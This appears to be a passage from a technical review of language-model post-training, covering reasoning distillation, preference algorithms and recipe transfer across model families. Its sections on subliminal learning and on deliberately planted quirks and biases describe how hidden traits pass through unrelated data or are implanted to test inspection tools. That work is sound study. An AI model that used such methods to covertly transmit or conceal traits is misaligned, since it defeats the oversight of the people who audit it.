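*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) paired each of eleven reasoning models, as teachers, with each of five base models, as students. Each teacher answered the same 5,000 competition problems three times, and the researchers fine-tuned every student on each resulting set. Each score is accuracy averaged over MATH-500, AMC 2023 and the AIME exams of 2024 and 2025, then over the three sets. The second column gives the teacher's own score on the same tests.

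| Teacher | Own score | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 61.9 | 51.8 | 33.3 | 28.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 33.0 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 34.2 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 31.2 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 47.3 | 29.6 | 28.1 |
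| Nemotron Super 49B | 82.3 | 72.2 | 56.4 | 48.3 | 33.0 | 23.7 |
| Magistral Small 24B | 71.0 | 68.8 | 52.2 | 47.6 | 30.6 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 71.8 | 53.4 | 45.0 | 26.4 | 22.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83.4 | 69.5 | 48.4 | 42.7 | 24.4 | 17.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 47.9 | 40.7 | 22.9 | 15.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus 14B | 72.7 | 54.1 | 40.2 | 35.2 | 18.2 | 14.5 |

A teacher's strength is a poor guide to how well it teaches. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 scores 91.2 but teaches worse than the 4-billion-parameter one in every column. Yang and colleagues conclude that it is critical for the data to suit the particular student, and they find no simple rule for pairing teachers with students.

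Some pairs of teachers rank differently depending on the student. DeepSeek-R1 is a better teacher than Qwen3-8B for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 (by 2.5 points) and for Llama (by 1.6), but a worse one for the other three students, by 4.6 to 5.4 points. The best teacher also nominally changes from student to student, but Qwen3-4B-Thinking is within 0.9 points of the best for all five. Phi-4 is the worst teacher for every student.

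About 91% of the variation among the 55 scores lies between students, about 9% between teachers, and less than 1% in the interaction between student and teacher. Only the student share includes what each model could do at the start, and the interaction is less than a tenth of the teacher effect. So most of what makes a good teacher here is common to all the students. Four of the five students are Qwen models, though, and teacher effects might differ more across a more varied set.

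Llama is an exception that needs more testing. It finished behind the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with every one of the eleven teachers, yet in DeepSeek's table it nearly matched a specialised Qwen of similar size. DeepSeek's training file was 160 times as large, so Llama may need more examples before it learns the teacher's way of working. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two comparisons also used different Qwen models.

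### Surprising but not foreign

Yang and colleagues also propose a way to predict, before training, how well a given set of worked answers will suit a given student. Earlier methods favoured answers to which the student already assigned high probability, but a model has little to learn from text it would have written anyway. Training on very improbable answers also worked badly in this study, so they looked for answers of intermediate probability.

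Their measure combines two numbers for each token $t_k$ of an answer. The *surprisal* $-\log p(t_k)$ is high when the student gives the token a low probability. The *rank* is the token's place in the student's list of candidates for that position, with 1 for the most probable. The Rank-Surprisal Ratio of a whole answer is

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \min(\text{rank}(t_k),\,100)}{\sum_k -\log p(t_k)}$$

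and lower is better. Take a token with probability 0.05, whose surprisal is about 3. If it is the student's third choice, the ratio is 1. If it is the fifteenth choice, the ratio is 5, because the student prefers so many alternatives. A token with probability 0.9 is the first choice but has a surprisal of only 0.1, which gives a ratio of about 9.5 and reflects how little there is to learn from it. A low score therefore goes to answers that depart from what the student would usually write while staying among the things it considers plausible.

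Within each student, ranking the eleven teachers' data sets by this ratio gave nearly the same order as the results. The rank correlation averaged 0.86, against 0.49 for surprisal alone and 0.59 for rank alone. The correlation depends somewhat on the cap on ranks, falling to 0.70 with a cap of 50.

It is less clear how much of the ratio's success depends on the particular student. Ranking the teachers for each student by their results with the other four students gives a correlation of about 0.9 with the actual results, so a measure could reach 0.86 just by identifying data that suit every student. The ratio does have the practical advantage of needing only 200 sample answers per teacher and no training runs.

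The selection experiments suggest the same thing. Selecting by the ratio from six candidate teachers gave Qwen3-30B-Thinking for all five students, which was the right choice for three of them. In a finer test, the researchers chose one answer per problem for each student from the 33 that eleven teachers had written. The students scored 6.4 to 8.4 points higher than with random choices, but only 0.9 points higher on average than with answers always taken from Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student did slightly worse than it did with that fixed teacher.

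### Puzzles or curated reasoning

A smaller study does include the missing first column. Shrestha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Warm Up Before You Train*, fine-tuned four base models on two sets of worked reasoning. One consisted of QwQ-32B's answers to Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out who is lying. The researchers kept wrong answers in. The other was s1K, a carefully curated collection covering mathematics, physics, law and other subjects. These are the gains in percentage points, where MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test:

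| Base model | MATH-500 before | Gain, puzzles | Gain, s1K | MMLU-Pro before | Gain, puzzles | Gain, s1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 43.8 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 29.2 | 9.0 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 41.2 | 24.0 | 12.5 | 18.3 | 9.2 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 20.6 | 8.1 | 11.8 | 21.1 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 55.6 | 21.8 | −4.1 | 52.7 | 10.0 | −17.8 |

In this comparison, the effect of the training data depends heavily on the base model. On MATH-500, training on the puzzles gave a score 26 points higher than training on s1K in the largest Qwen model and about 4 points lower in DeepSeek-Math, though the 4-point difference is within the reported spread. The researchers attribute part of the harm s1K did to the 14-billion-parameter model to its training settings. With other settings, s1K gave that model small gains, which makes the difference between base models smaller but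 doesn't eliminate it.

Logic puzzles contain no school mathematics, so the gains on MATH-500 can't come from new mathematical knowledge. The long reasoning matters, since the 3-billion-parameter Qwen's MATH-500 score fell to 11% when it trained on short puzzle answers from a model that doesn't reason at length. This resembles the priming of Llama on Countdown. DeepSeek-Math started lowest and gained least from the puzzles. That would make sense if training on such data mainly helps a model use what it already knows, but the 3-billion-parameter Qwen gained only slightly more, even though its starting score was twice as high.

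### Which sentences come from the teacher

In *Where Did This Sentence Come From*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem by examining the distilled model's output to see whether a student still behaves like its teacher on new questions or reverts to its original behavior.

They had distilled models answer AIME 2024 and GPQA questions, split the answers into sentences, and then ran the same text through three models: the teacher, the student as it was before distillation, and the distilled model. Each model assigns every sentence a probability, the geometric mean of the probabilities of its tokens. With $p_T$, $p_S$ and $p_D$ for the three models in that order, and two thresholds $\alpha$ and $\beta$, a sentence is

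- *shared* if all three probabilities lie within $\alpha$ of one another,
- otherwise a *teacher sentence* if $p_T - p_S > \beta$,
- a *student sentence* if $p_S - p_T > \beta$,
- and *boosted* in the remaining cases, where teacher and student roughly agree but distillation has changed the probability, usually upwards.

Suppose a distilled model writes "Let me check this with a small case" with probability 0.8. If the probability was 0.7 for the teacher and 0.2 for the student before distillation, the sentence most likely came from the teacher. If it was 0.4 for both, distillation strengthened something the student could already do.

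Teacher sentences and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output on average. Teacher sentences were most common near the beginning, where the distilled models analyse the question and plan. Liu and colleagues think this is partly because the original student couldn't produce the marker that opens the reasoning. Boosted sentences became common soon after.

Boosted sentences were not always associated with correct answers. In LIMO-v2, a model distilled from several teachers, correct answers contained more boosted sentences in the later stages than incorrect ones did. In DeepSeek's 7- and 8-billion-parameter students the opposite was true, with boosted sentences more common in wrong answers. The researchers conclude that distillation activates patterns inside the student whether or not they help. The same training file could therefore produce different results in different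 base models, because each base has its own patterns to strengthen.

However, the method can overstate the student's contribution. The original student scores each sentence given everything the distilled model wrote before it. Once the first few sentences have set up a careful, self-checking style, the original student may rate the next one as likely, even though it would never have started that way itself. A boosted sentence is therefore one the student could continue with, not necessarily one it tends to write on its own. Liu and colleagues also worked with Qwen students, so their results don't show whether Llama takes more or less from the teacher.

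### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student can also pick up a trait that doesn't appear in the teacher's text, an effect they named *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic design. A system prompt gives the teacher a trait, for instance an obsession with cats. The teacher then continues sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982", and the student trains on those continuations, which never mention cats. When asked afterwards for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats.

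Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Another group later reproduced it in a small Gemma model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, and that it occurs whether the teacher got its trait from a prompt or from fine-tuning.

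A simplified calculation suggests why a common origin would matter. Let the student have weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher be a fine-tuned copy with weights $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ contains the trait. On any prompt, however unrelated, the two models' outputs differ by about $J\delta$, where $J$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student takes a small step towards the teacher's output, with learning rate $\eta$ and a squared-error loss, its weights change by $\Delta = \eta J^\top J \delta$, and

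$$\Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step can't point away from the change that gave the teacher its trait, even if the prompt was about numbers. This isn't guaranteed for a student with different starting weights, because its $J$ is different and $\delta$ has no particular meaning for its weights. The calculation holds only for small steps and a fine-tuned teacher. Moving towards the teacher's weights also needn't produce the trait, which may be why the effect is unreliable.

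Later work limits the claim. Draganov and colleagues (2026) found that traits can pass between different models when the training prompts cover a broad range of subjects, so a shared origin is not necessary. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits often become stronger in the student along with, or instead of, the teacher's own. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, the lightweight fine-tuning method that Itzhak and colleagues also used. The study concentrates on models with public weights because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If its explanation is right, subliminal learning depends on the fine-tuning method as well as on the pair of models.

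In comparisons between base models, one student may therefore do better than another because it is related to the teacher, not because of any skill it acquired in pretraining. Most of the examples above also use models that had already been through post-training, so "the same model" there means the same post-training as well as the same pretraining.

Yang and colleagues' table allows a rough check of whether worked reasoning transfers better between models that started from the same weights. Qwen3-4B-Thinking presumably began as the Qwen3 4B base that appears among the students, and that pair finished 2.0 points above what the teacher's and student's averages would predict. But the same student also finished 2.0 points above prediction with Qwen3-8B, which is a different size and so cannot share its weights. Any small advantage seems to come from belonging to the same family, perhaps through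 similar formats and training data, rather than from identical starting weights.

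## Does the best preference-training method depend on the base model?

The distillation studies keep the training text fixed and change the student. People who invent training algorithms usually start every run from the same model and change the algorithm instead. Preference training suits this design because several algorithms can learn from the same preferred and rejected responses. The choice of algorithm can matter a good deal. DPO moved a small Llama model's stance on immigration much further than PPO or SimPO did with identical pairs. It is harder to find out whether a ranking of algorithms on one base model holds on another.

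### Four ways to learn from a preference

Take a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$.

To use PPO, developers first train a separate reward model to score $y_w$ above $y_l$. The language model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

DPO skips the reward model and trains on the pair directly. For any response $y$, let $r(y)$ compare its probability under the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with its probability under the model that training started from, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (usually an SFT model):

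$$r(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

DPO then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y_w) - r(y_l)]\big)$$

$\beta$ is a constant chosen before training, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start, both values of $r$ are zero and the loss is about 0.69. If training moves $r(y_w)$ to +5 and $r(y_l)$ to −5, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the input to $\sigma$ is 1 and the loss drops to about 0.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the two values of $r$, so it can fall even while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as $r(y_l)$ falls more than $r(y_w)$.

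*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains on single responses labeled "desirable" or "undesirable", so it doesn't need preference pairs. Let $r$ be the same logarithm as in DPO, for a single response, and let $z_0$ be an estimate of how far the model has drifted overall. With the default weights, the loss is $1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))$ for a desirable response and $1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))$ for an undesirable one. KTO treats a preference pair as two separate examples. Because $\sigma$ flattens at both ends, responses with an extreme $r$ hardly affect training. This reduces the harm from wrong labels, but it also means the model learns little from examples that are correctly labeled but difficult.

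SimPO drops the starting model from the formula. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, score a response by its average log-probability per token and require the preferred one to win by a margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Their reason is that the finished model generates text from its own probabilities, without reference to the starting model. They found that after DPO, the preferred response had the higher average probability in only about half of the training pairs.

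The objectives of PPO, DPO and KTO all compare the model being trained with the model it started from, which is some reason to expect the best algorithm to depend on the base model.

### One base model, with each part varied in turn

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that the Allen Institute had trained with SFT. They scored each model on 11 benchmarks and averaged over categories such as reasoning, coding and safety. The starting SFT model scored 56.8.

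They first ran DPO on 14 preference data sets, and the average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The worst data set came from Chatbot Arena votes, and training on it cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The best was a version of UltraFeedback that averages separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty.

Next they compared PPO with DPO on five of the data sets, using the same labelled pairs for both. PPO scored higher on all five, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and by 0.7 on average. This difference was statistically significant but small compared with the 9.5 points between the best and worst data sets. PPO's average lead on safety, 2.3 points, came entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where it scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four data sets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other.

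Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised PPO's average from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly through a better GSM8K score. Giving PPO a mix of prompts with more mathematics and code lowered the average a little.

At the end they repeated the main comparisons on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which makes it possible to fill in a second row of the table of base models and recipes (turned on its side here):

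| Training | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 56.8 | 61.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 61.0 | 64.1 |
| SFT, then PPO, reward model the same size | 62.2 | 64.9 |
| SFT, then PPO, 70B reward model | 62.8 | 65.8 |
| Same, with the mixed prompts | 62.4 | 58.9 |

PPO with the 70-billion-parameter reward model beat DPO by 1.8 points on Llama 2 and 1.7 on Llama 3, so its advantage barely depended on the base model. (The accompanying text has DPO ahead of PPO on Llama 3 and calls this the same trend as before, which must be a slip.) Mixed prompts lowered Llama 2's score by only 0.4 points but Llama 3's by 6.9, with the reasoning score falling from 60.8 to 40.6. The larger drop may come from one unstable run, since Ivison and colleagues reused the same hyperparameters and the table shows no spread over seeds.

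The averages also don't show that the effect on reasoning reversed between base models. DPO raised Llama 2's reasoning score from 47.8 to 50.9 but lowered Llama 3's from 58.6 to 56.2. PPO with a reward model of the same size also raised the score for Llama 2 and lowered it for Llama 3.

None of this was visible from the first base alone. If $M_m$ is the average effect of method $m$ over all base models and $I_{1,m}$ is its interaction with base 1, then two methods $m$ and $n$ differ on that base by

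$$(M_m - M_n) + (I_{1,m} - I_{1,n})$$

An experiment on base 1 measures only the sum of the two brackets. Running more seeds makes the estimate of that sum more precise but can't show how much each bracket contributes.

### Pythia and Llama

Ethayarajh and colleagues did use two families, with four sizes of Pythia (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and three sizes of the first Llama (7, 13 and 30 billion). They trained every model on the same mix of three preference datasets. GPT-4 judged whether each model's response was better than the response in the data that SFT would have taught it to copy.

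Without SFT, KTO beat DPO at all three Llama sizes, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. On Pythia, there was no significant difference. When SFT came first, the two methods performed about equally from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. KTO's advantage therefore depended on both the base model and whether SFT came first. One cause seems to be that DPO without SFT made responses much longer, with models rambling and inventing whole conversations, while KTO kept the length roughly constant.

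Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum capacity before differences between the methods appear. Capacity can't just mean the number of parameters, because the largest Pythia has more than the smallest Llama. It could mean quality, since only the two larger Llama models ever matched the responses in the data. If all of a weak model's answers lose to those responses, the judge's verdicts do little to distinguish the methods.

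The learning rate may also partly explain KTO's tie on Pythia. Unless they stated otherwise, the researchers ran every method at DPO's default rate, yet they report that KTO's best rate is usually 2 to 10 times higher. KTO won on Llama even at DPO's rate.

### Nine methods on two versions of Mistral

Meng and colleagues compared nine preference methods on Mistral 7B in two set-ups. In one, they fine-tuned the base model themselves on general conversations and then used UltraFeedback pairs. In the other, they started from Mistral's own instruction-tuned model and had it write new responses to the same prompts, which a small ranking model sorted into preferred and rejected. These are win rates against two versions of GPT-4 for four of the methods, with the AlpacaEval 2 figures corrected for length:

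| Method | AlpacaEval 2, own SFT | AlpacaEval 2, Mistral Instruct | Arena-Hard, own SFT | Arena-Hard, Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 16.6 | 21.0 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 10.4 | 16.3 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 | 5.6 | 17.9 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 23.8 | 6.9 | 22.6 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the nine methods ranked similarly in the two set-ups, with the same top three and a rank correlation of about 0.8. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical requests, the correlation between the same set-ups was about −0.2. DPO fell from second to seventh, and CPO, which adds an SFT term to the loss, rose from seventh to first, ahead of SimPO. This reordering can't be attributed to pretraining, because the set-ups differ in their earlier post-training and in their preference pairs.

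SimPO's lead over DPO is better supported across model families. On AlpacaEval 2, it was 6.4 and 5.3 points in the two Mistral set-ups and 4.4 points on Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B.

The ranking of methods can also change when the base model stays the same. Meng and colleagues' first set-up copies the recipe for Zephyr, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, and they found DPO ahead of KTO on chat. Ethayarajh and colleagues applied their methods to Zephyr's own SFT model with the same UltraFeedback data, and KTO scored 53.5 on the math benchmark GSM8K against 40.0 for DPO. The rankings may differ because the tests were different, or because the methods were tuned with different amounts of care.

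### Equal effort for every method

Changing KTO's relative weight on desirable responses and its strength setting moved the Zephyr model's GSM8K score between about 43 and 54. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, one choice of weight took KTO from more than 8 points ahead of DPO to more than 13 behind. The best settings also vary with the starting model. For KTO's $\beta$, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 0.05 for Llama 3 8B after SFT, 0.25 for Meta's instruction-tuned version and 0.5 for the small instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 without further SFT. A fair comparison should therefore keep the number of settings tried and the rule for choosing among them the same for every base model, rather than the settings themselves.

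A method can score higher just because more of its settings were tried. Suppose two methods are equally good and their scores vary from setting to setting along a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 4 settings will land about 1.0 point above the average, and the best of 16 about 1.8. A method with two hyperparameters to search, at four values each, would then appear to beat a method with one by more than 0.7 points, PPO's entire average lead over DPO in the Tülu 2 experiment. Choosing the settings on one set of questions and reporting scores on another removes the part of this advantage that is due to luck.

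*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes tuning preference methods as unavoidable and often expensive. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that two newer methods, KTO and SimPO, each have an extra setting to tune, and reports that its own method beats them without one. Like the results for KTO and SimPO, that result comes from the method's inventors, who have good reason to know its best settings and less reason to search for a rival's.

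Every method should also start from the same SFT model, since KTO's advantage on Llama largely disappeared when SFT came first. Each should train on the same preference pairs and be run with several seeds, so that a lucky run doesn't determine the ranking. PPO can share only the labelled data with the other methods, because it also trains on responses it generates during training.

The August 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that DPO is not universally better than PPO, and that carefully tuned PPO can match or beat it on hard tasks. The textbook still draws on studies from 2024 for this comparison.

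### Planted quirks

Some researchers compare recipes by how they affect a model's other abilities while teaching it one narrow behaviour. They plant this behaviour, or quirk, on purpose to test whether tools for inspecting a model's internals find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in any military conversation. They used seven recipes based on SFT or DPO and adjusted the learning rate and amount of data until each recipe produced the quirk about equally often. Because the recipes are matched on this result rather than on their settings, any other differences between the resulting models are side effects of the recipes.

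Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, measured those side effects on 19 of the models. They used MMLU and MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to chat questions out of 10. Averaged over the quirks, their scores are:

| Recipe | Models | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before planting | | 38.6 | 5.34 |
| DPO, quirk data only | 3 | 38.6 | 5.24 |
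| DPO, with unrelated data mixed in | 3 | 39.0 | 5.01 |
| DPO, within OLMo's original preference stage | 3 | 40.3 | 5.31 |
| SFT, quirk data only | 5 | 38.1 | 4.87 |
| SFT, with unrelated data mixed in | 5 | 36.6 | 4.12 |

Wang and colleagues calculate that a random DPO model outranks a random SFT model with probability 0.90 on MMLU and 0.88 on MT-Bench. But much of the gap comes from the filler data. With only quirk data, SFT trails DPO by about half a point on MMLU and 0.4 on MT-Bench. Szablewski and colleagues found after their experiments that the conversations they had mixed in contained many duplicates, so repetition, as well as SFT itself, may have hurt the SFT models.

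Wang and colleagues' own experiment is better controlled. They planted three biases in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, such as diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis whatever the evidence. SFT and DPO each got the same number of settings to try, with three seeds per setting, but over different learning rates, because the usable range for SFT is about ten times higher. They kept only the models that had learned the bias reliably, then tested them on 100 general medical questions:

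| Bias | Accuracy kept after SFT | Accuracy kept after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 74% | 88% |
| Race | 89% | 99% |
| Gender | 79% | 96% |

The method labelled DPO here combines DPO with the SFT objective, a term Wang and colleagues added to directly raise the probability of the preferred response. The average rate of the age bias was 63% with this term and 17% without it, and 43% of the answers without it were unreadable. Wang and colleagues also tested whether DPO preserves ability because its loss ties the model to its starting point. Adding a similar tie to SFT changed medical accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points, so the tie doesn't explain DPO's advantage. DPO doesn't preserve all behavior, since training on general preference pairs reduced refusals in the same small OLMo 2.

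DPO also performed best on a third starting model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, when Wang and colleagues retrained 80 SFT models that another group had released. All three starting models were already post-trained. But each had different planted behaviours and data, so the three results can't be compared to measure how much the methods' relative performance depends on the starting model.

Szablewski and colleagues repeated their experiment with all three quirks on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, so it can test whether the ranking of recipes depends on the model. They measured how easily the inspection tools identified each quirk. The recipes ranked much the same on OLMo and Gemma for Italian food, the results for submarines were mixed, and the rankings for cake baking differed substantially. Three runs of the OLMo cake-baking models with the training data in different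 orders gave nearly the same scores, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference for that quirk. On both models and for every quirk, planting the quirk inside the original preference stage made it the hardest or second hardest to find with two of the tools.

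## What else changes when a recipe is moved to another model family?

Researchers usually change a recipe when they move it to another base model. The old learning rate may not suit the new model, some of the training data came from the old model, and the new model may already have learned part of what the recipe is meant to train. Each change makes sense by itself, but the two base models no longer go through quite the same recipe, so a difference between them can come from the changes as well as from pretraining.

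Tülu 3 is a well-documented case because the Allen Institute published both the original recipe and an adaptation. The institute built the recipe on Llama 3.1 in 2024 and soon applied it to its own OLMo 2. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes the transfer in detail.

### From Llama 3.1 to OLMo 2

Both versions consist of SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, and Walsh and colleagues found that all three stages carried over easily. The SFT data hardly changed. OLMo 2 had little training in languages other than English, so the researchers tried removing the multilingual examples, but this lowered the average score by about half a point. GPT-4o still judged the preference data. The reinforcement learning still used the training problems from GSM8K and MATH, along with instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs.

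The settings changed much more:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT prompts | 939,000 | 939,000 | 939,000 | 939,000 | 866,000 |
| SFT learning rate | 5×10⁻⁶ | 2×10⁻⁶ | 2×10⁻⁵ | 5×10⁻⁶ | 4×10⁻⁶ |
| DPO learning rate | 5×10⁻⁷ | 2×10⁻⁷ | 1×10⁻⁶ | 8×10⁻⁷ | 2×10⁻⁶ |
| Reinforcement learning algorithm | PPO | PPO | PPO | PPO | GRPO |
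| Rounds of reinforcement learning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

After its first round, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored lower on GSM8K and MATH than an earlier development model, so the researchers trained it for two more rounds, first on GSM8K alone and then on MATH alone. They also collected new preference pairs, about 367,000 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, compared with 271,000 for the smaller Llama.

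The two projects share ten tests. On average over these, DPO and RLVR together added 5.9 points to the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 5.1 to the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which suggests that the recipe works about equally well on both. Individual tests agree less:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, after SFT | Llama 3.1 8B, final | OLMo 2 7B, after SFT | OLMo 2 7B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 87.6 | 74.6 | 85.1 |
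| MATH | 31.5 | 43.7 | 25.3 | 32.5 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 72.8 | 82.4 | 66.9 | 72.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 34.5 | 10.2 | 29.1 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 | 85.5 | 94.6 | 93.3 |

Llama lost 7.6 points of safety after SFT and OLMo 2 lost 1.3. Pretraining could explain the gap, since Lu and colleagues showed that the last text used in pretraining can affect how well a model's refusals survive DPO. But the preference pairs and the learning rates also differed, and either could produce the gap.

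The recipe also kept changing on its original base. According to *Welcome to Open Instruct*, the front page of Ai2's training code, a version of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 trained with GRPO came out in February 2025 and beat the PPO version on almost every test. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 was also trained with GRPO, so comparing it with the original Tülu 3 would mix the effects of the base model and the newer algorithm.

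### Tokenizer, template and length

A tokenizer splits text into the pieces that a model reads, and each model family has its own. Soon after first releasing the post-trained OLMo 2 models, Walsh and colleagues discovered that the post-training software had dropped the base model's custom rules for the first rough split of a text. When familiar words and numbers are split into unfamiliar pieces, a model loses some of the benefit of its pretraining for reasons unrelated to the recipe. The developers retrained all the affected models and relabelled the earlier ones as previews. They were working with their own base model and their own recipe, so outsiders combining two families could easily make the same mistake without noticing.

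Chat templates are a smaller problem in SFT, because the model trains on the template before evaluation. Lambert and colleagues tried five templates on Llama 3.0, and Llama's own scored lowest, though the differences were small. So a template from the same family is not necessarily the best choice, even if it looks like the neutral one.

Length limits can also favour one base over another. OLMo 2 was pretrained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, whereas Meta trained Llama 3.1 to handle far longer ones. The Tülu 3 recipe fits the shorter window, with SFT examples of up to 4,096 tokens and reinforcement learning prompts and answers of up to 2,048 each. A recipe that teaches long reasoning would not fit, so the easy transfer of Tülu 3 is weak evidence of how such a recipe would transfer.

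The same token limit also allows different amounts of text in different families, because their tokenizers differ. In Tülu 3's reinforcement learning, a correct answer earns 10 points and an answer that doesn't finish within the limit loses 10. A base model that writes longer answers, or whose tokenizer splits mathematics into more tokens, incurs this penalty more often even when its reasoning is just as good. None of the Tülu 3 or OLMo 2 experiments described here varied the limit alone, so the size of this effect is unknown.

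### Settings tuned on the first model

Walsh and colleagues report as a key finding that OLMo 2 needed significantly higher learning rates than Llama 3.1. The table above supports this for DPO, where OLMo 2 used 1.6 to 10 times the rate of the Llama models. For SFT the evidence is mixed. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 used the same rate as the smaller Llama. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the chosen rate is 2×10⁻⁵ in the text, but the published list of trials goes no higher than 1×10⁻⁵. There, three runs of two passes at 1×10⁻⁵ scored between 49.59 and 49.97, and three passes at 4×10⁻⁶ scored 49.76. Llama's setting would probably have lowered the small OLMo 2's score very little at this stage.

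The best learning rate also depends on the data. Lambert and colleagues ran DPO on the 70-billion-parameter Llama with two preference mixes:

| Learning rate | Mix 1 | Mix 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5×10⁻⁷ | 72.74 | 71.14 |
| 2×10⁻⁷ | 71.17 | 74.35 |

The first mix is better by 1.6 points at the higher rate, but the second is better by 3.2 points at the lower rate. A researcher who fixed the rate in advance could have concluded that either mix was better, depending on the rate chosen. The same can happen when comparing two base models.

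Some of the settings sit in the software, where a paper may not mention them. Lambert and colleagues noticed that models trained with their own code scored differently from models trained elsewhere on the same data. They traced most of the gap to how the code averaged the training error. Suppose a batch holds two responses with $n_1$ and $n_2$ tokens and total errors $l_1$ and $l_2$. If the code processes them together, the average is

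$$\frac{l_1 + l_2}{n_1 + n_2}$$

and every token counts equally. If it processes them separately to save memory and then averages, the result is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{l_1}{n_1} + \frac{l_2}{n_2}\right)$$

and every response counts equally. With responses of 10 and 990 tokens, a token in the short one then weighs 99 times as much as a token in the long one. The researchers avoided the problem by adding up the errors instead of averaging them. In the OLMo 2 trials, three passes at 4×10⁻⁶ scored 49.76 with the sum and 48.25 with the average. That difference of 1.5 points is larger than the difference between the learning rates in the same list. It also depends on memory and hardware, so a larger base model, which needs smaller batches, could get a different recipe from the same configuration file.

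### Data from one family's models

In Tülu 3, GPT-4o wrote many of the SFT responses, so those responses are foreign to Llama and OLMo 2 alike. The preference pairs are a different matter. For part of the data, one of the two responses comes from the SFT model that is about to go through DPO, because Lambert and colleagues found that this improved the results. When the recipe moves, the developer must either keep the old pairs, which no longer contain the model's own writing, or generate new ones, which changes the data. Walsh and colleagues generated new ones, separately for each size. (López-Ávila and colleagues' safety recipe, in which each model writes its own refusals, raises the same difficulty.)

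The other responses changed because of a change in licensing policy. For OLMo 2, the developers used only outside models with permissive licences, including several sizes of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, so the second base model learned from different examples.
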